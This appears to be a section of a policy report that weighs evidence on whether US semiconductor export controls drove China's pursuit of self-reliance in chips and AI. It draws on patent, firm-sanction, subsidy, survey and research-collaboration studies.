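China's refusal of the H20 cannot show what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted chips. The offer came after almost three years of controls, and three months after Washington had in effect banned the H20. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China knows the United States could cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary pause does not change this. So Beijing would have refused the H20 even if past American measures were the only reason it had hardened its position.

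The H20 was also fairly easy to refuse, because it was poorly suited to training large models. Beijing admitted limited numbers of the better H200 in the summer of 2026, so Brookings overstated the case when it argued that China's authorities would not let companies use American chips even if the companies wanted to. Chinese policy evidently depended on both who made a chip and how much Chinese laboratories needed it.

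### Trends that began before the controls

If China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, signs of it should appear well before 2018. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, found one such sign in patents. They extracted scientific phrases from the titles and abstracts of the 6.7 million invention patents produced in China and filed with the Chinese patent office, then looked for the same phrases in earlier research papers. A battery patent that mentions "copper redox", for example, is linked to earlier papers that used the term. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of these links and American papers for 32%. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 the Chinese share was 26% and the American share 17%.

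Chen and Esposito also looked at where each phrase first appeared. Among phrases no more than ten years old when the inventor applied for the patent, the share that originated in China rose from 7% to 46%. But 41% of older phrases came from the United States and only 3% from China.

By 2025, Chinese patents in AI and semiconductors also had more in common with Chinese papers than with American ones. In high-performance computing, quantum technology and biotechnology, Chinese patents still had slightly more in common with American papers.

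The trend runs from 2000, so it cannot have begun with the ZTE ban. But part of it reflects how many more papers Chinese scientists now publish, because each new paper is another possible match. A shared phrase also does not prove that an inventor learned the idea from a Chinese paper. Even if China is self-reliant in science, it may not be in manufacturing, because its engineers can understand how an advanced chip works and still lack the machines to make it.

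Newspaper coverage changed more abruptly than patenting. Tan and colleagues found that talk of self-reliance jumped in April 2018, which continuity alone does not explain. The jump is consistent with either reaction or mobilization, because officials frightened by the ZTE ban and officials who saw it as a useful lesson would have put much the same words in the newspapers. A similar count of articles about AI from before and after October 2022 would be a better test of the chip controls' effect.

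Spending is no easier to interpret. The Big Fund for semiconductors grew by nearly half from its first phase to its second and by about two-thirds from its second to its third. It grew faster after the chip controls, but three phases are too few to establish a pattern, and each new generation of chips costs more to develop than the last.

### What happened to companies that lost American supplies

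Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that export controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research, and they doubt that the controls will work in the long run. They make a legal argument that governments should interpret the WTO's security exception narrowly, so that it would not cover AI models and chips that are commercial or have both civilian and military uses. Testing their claim about research requires comparing companies that lost access to American goods with similar companies that did not.

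An American rule from 2007 allows an unusually good comparison. The Commerce Department wanted to restrict sales to China of civilian goods that could also help its military. It first proposed 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods Washington dropped. Relative to the second group, the firms that lost access:

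- cut their imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5%;
- raised their research spending by 49.1%;
- applied for 41.3% more patents, including many in fields unrelated to the restricted goods.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also responded. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, which means they more than quadrupled.

This is good evidence that companies themselves reacted, because both groups of firms had the same government and national plans. Private firms accounted for most of the response, so orders from Beijing are an unlikely explanation. The comparison still has a weakness, because American officials chose which goods to keep on the list mainly for their military value, and the Chinese state may have favoured firms that used those goods for the same reason. The rule did cover some semiconductors, but the study is not about AI,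 and losing one component is a smaller problem than losing every leading AI chip.

Research on the Entity List gives less consistent results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) matched Chinese firms that Washington put on the list between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted firms. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. Most of the decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing those collaborators caused much of it.

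By contrast, *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), a study of 2,891 manufacturers on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023, found that sanctioned firms applied for more patents. Patent quality fell, mainly at state-owned firms and in fields that China's industrial policy did not favour. Firms may have filed weaker patents to look innovative, or turned to unfamiliar research that had not yet produced much.

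Studies also disagree about whether sanctioned firms spent more on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase between 2015 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the research intensity of sanctioned manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the year after they were sanctioned. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise because sales fall. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being added to the Entity List reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, although most sanctioned firms survived. If a firm's sales halve and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity doubles.

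The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones. Han, Jiang and Mei found that sanctioned firms and their customers became less profitable and less inventive, while firms further up the supply chain became more productive and did more original research. The 2007 rule had a similar effect on suppliers. By analogy, chip controls may hurt Chinese AI laboratories but help Chinese chipmakers, and controls on chipmaking tools may hurt the chipmakers but help Chinese toolmakers.

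Han and colleagues also found that companies in sectors favoured by Chinese industrial policy became less separated from American technology. This fits poorly with the continuity hypothesis. China's planners wanted stronger companies long before the controls, but their support had been bringing those companies closer to American technology.

Beijing often compensated sanctioned firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms under the strictest American rules received more government financial support, and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* attributes part of the rise in research intensity to subsidies. So the state reacted to American measures, whether or not it had already been looking for a reason to support those firms.

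None of these studies of companies reports an effect on AI in particular.

### The few studies of AI

Liu and Wen (2025), in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, studied 168 Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. Companies that were better at learning from Chinese universities were more inclined to explore new fields, while those that relied on Western patents were less inclined. These correlations do not show whether being listed changed what any company did.

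A 2026 conference paper, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, found that AI benchmark scores rose after successive American restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But scores were rising quickly worldwide in those years, so the restrictions may not have caused the gains.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, reasoned that restrictions make open models more attractive, because a developer can run and adapt an open model without relying on an American supplier. To test this, they counted how often people on GitHub, a site for sharing software, "forked" a project, or copied it to work on it themselves. They examined the weeks around four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

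Around these dates, weekly forks (copies) of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers whom Jin and colleagues associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. The first increase was about twelve times the second, but was still only one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

A bigger problem is that the paper assigned developers to countries by the hour of the day, counting activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the paper's hours do too, the "Chinese" group includes the whole working day in Europe and India, and the morning on the American east coast.

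The choice of dates is also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American chip factories and was not an export control. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release could have drawn developers to open models regardless of American policy.

Jin and colleagues also counted papers about making AI work with less computing power, for example by compressing models. After October 2022, China's output of such papers grew relative to America's, as one would expect if Chinese laboratories were short of chips. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, so the measure would also rise if Chinese scientists were publishing more about every part of AI.

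They describe all this as an association. They also trace official Chinese support for open innovation to 2015, well before the chip controls. The controls may have made open models more useful to a government that already liked them.

### Sun's argument about subsidies

Chip controls could also change what Chinese companies want. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that they strengthen the Chinese system they are meant to weaken, through a loop with four steps:

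1. American controls reduce the supply of foreign chips.
2. Chinese companies come to depend more on domestic computing power, which the state subsidizes.
3. That dependence gives them a stronger reason to follow the state's priorities.
4. To meet the performance targets that bring further support, they acquire abilities wherever they can, including by distilling American models.

Washington responds to the distillation with tighter controls, and the loop begins again.

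The subsidies favour Chinese chips. Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it does not. In Hangzhou the rates are 30% and 20%. Over a year of training, a difference of ten percentage points can be worth millions of yuan, which gives companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even if nobody orders them to.

But the sums are small for a leading laboratory. Shenzhen's first batch of vouchers, in March 2025, gave nearly 200 million yuan to about 40 companies, an average of about 5 million yuan each. That is less than a server with eight H200 chips later cost on China's unofficial market. Vouchers of this size could influence a start-up but would hardly change ByteDance's or Alibaba's plans.

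Sun's fourth step is the least certain. A laboratory would have good reason to distil a better model even without subsidies, and Sun concedes that companies may do it just because American models are easy to access. Sun argues that the American response would reinforce the loop whatever the companies' motive.

Beijing also contributes to the loop. When it limited imports of H200s, it made companies more dependent on domestic computing power. If Chinese officials do this after Washington has relaxed a control, they must have their own reasons for wanting that dependence.

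Sun thinks the loop would break if Chinese chips became so inferior that companies could no longer train competitive models on them. Dependence would then lead to failure, and following the state's priorities would bring little reward. Sun does not think this has happened yet, and cites the researcher Lennart Heim. Heim has acknowledged that China can still build competitive individual models, because training one takes only a fraction of the country's computing capacity. Supporters of strict controls could answer that the controls might succeed by creating the conditions Sun describes.

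### Whether the public turned against American technology

Mobilization works better if the public responds to American pressure, and experiments suggest that it does. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Some people wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular, but support for trade with other countries also fell. Experiments like these are better evidence of cause and effect than an ordinary poll.

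China Pulse's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), based on a survey of 2,506 people between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, reports that the public would support retaliation against new American export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy. The most popular method was restricting rare earth exports. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan*, a press report apparently based on the same survey, puts support for retaliation at 62% and support for negotiating over chip controls at only 4%. The 4% figure may mean that people rejected negotiation, or only that they preferred another answer on a list.

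Yet few Chinese people seem to want self-reliance for its own sake. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 60% preferred global free trade, 21% preferred a trade bloc of friendly countries, and 18% preferred less commerce and more self-reliance. The Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 61% wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment in its dealings with Washington.

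Together, the surveys suggest that a leader could win support for self-reliance by talking about American restrictions, but they do not show that public opinion influenced policy. The party controls the news, and people who read every day that Washington is suppressing China may repeat it to an interviewer. The Chicago Council itself warns about the closed media environment and self-censorship. The survey questions were about trade, technology in general or relations with the United States, and none of the published results is about AI.

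### Whether scientific cooperation survived

American and Chinese scientists kept working together on AI safety despite the China Initiative and the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at who writes AI safety papers with American researchers. China overtook Britain as their most common foreign partner in 2017 and has stayed first since.

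The data provide almost no evidence about the effect of the chip controls, though. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete, so the series ends less than three months after the controls of October 2022. Most papers published in those months would already have been under way when the controls began. China's rank is also a rough measure, because it could stay the same even if the number of joint papers fell. And most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author.

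Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the China Initiative reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%. The reduction was greater for productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated. If AI was such a field, its leading Chinese researchers may have lost more than the average, but the study does not give a figure for AI.

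*The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts all Chinese scientific papers in Scopus, a large database. Chinese scientists did not withdraw from foreign cooperation, as their papers with foreign co-authors increased from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025. Papers without foreign co-authors increased faster, so their share rose from 77% to 82%. Chinese scientists had good reason to keep foreign partners, because papers with foreign co-authors continued to have far more influence than purely Chinese ones.

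These counts include partners from every country, so they could hide a decline in work with Americans.

### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls can accept that American pressure hardened Chinese intentions, because a government may badly want independence and still not have enough chips. Perry World House argues that strict controls would now do little to increase China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, which Beijing will continue in any case, but would hold back its AI. This assumes that new American controls no longer do much to drive that pursuit. If Beijing is still reacting to each new control, tighter ones would strengthen its push for self-sufficiency more than the argument allows.

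David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization in Washington, thinks computing power is likely to decide the competition. A company with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith credits American and allied controls with much of the widening gap between the best American and Chinese chips.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) includes an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. That percentage could fall even if the Chinese companies make more chips each year, as long as Nvidia's output grows faster.

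China's growing self-sufficiency in AI chips, which reached 41% in 2025, does not necessarily contradict these figures, because self-sufficiency is a share and can rise when foreign supplies fall. A country that uses 10 of its own chips and 90 foreign ones is 10% self-sufficient. If it loses 75 of the foreign chips, it becomes 40% self-sufficient without making any more of its own. Chinese companies did increase production in these years, so scarcity can explain only part of the rise.

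The main evidence on the other side is the quality of Chinese models, which were close to the best American ones on benchmarks by October 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

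However, benchmarks may understate the effects of a chip shortage. They measure a country's best models, and a country with few chips can concentrate them on one or two models. The shortage would show more clearly in how many experiments its laboratories run and how many customers they can serve, which benchmarks do not measure.

Supporters can also say that nobody has tried strict controls. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) calls the current rules "the worst of both worlds" because important technology still reaches China while American companies have less incentive to invest. American chips helped Chinese developers catch up, so their progress is stronger evidence against the controls Washington enforced than against tighter ones. But Washington has been closing gaps in its rules since 2023, and *How Much Progress Has There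 Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little historical reason to think controls can preserve a technological lead for long.

It is hard to tell how scarce computing power is in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Owners may have become more secretive in response, especially if they were using smuggled chips. The study's database covers only 10% to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance.
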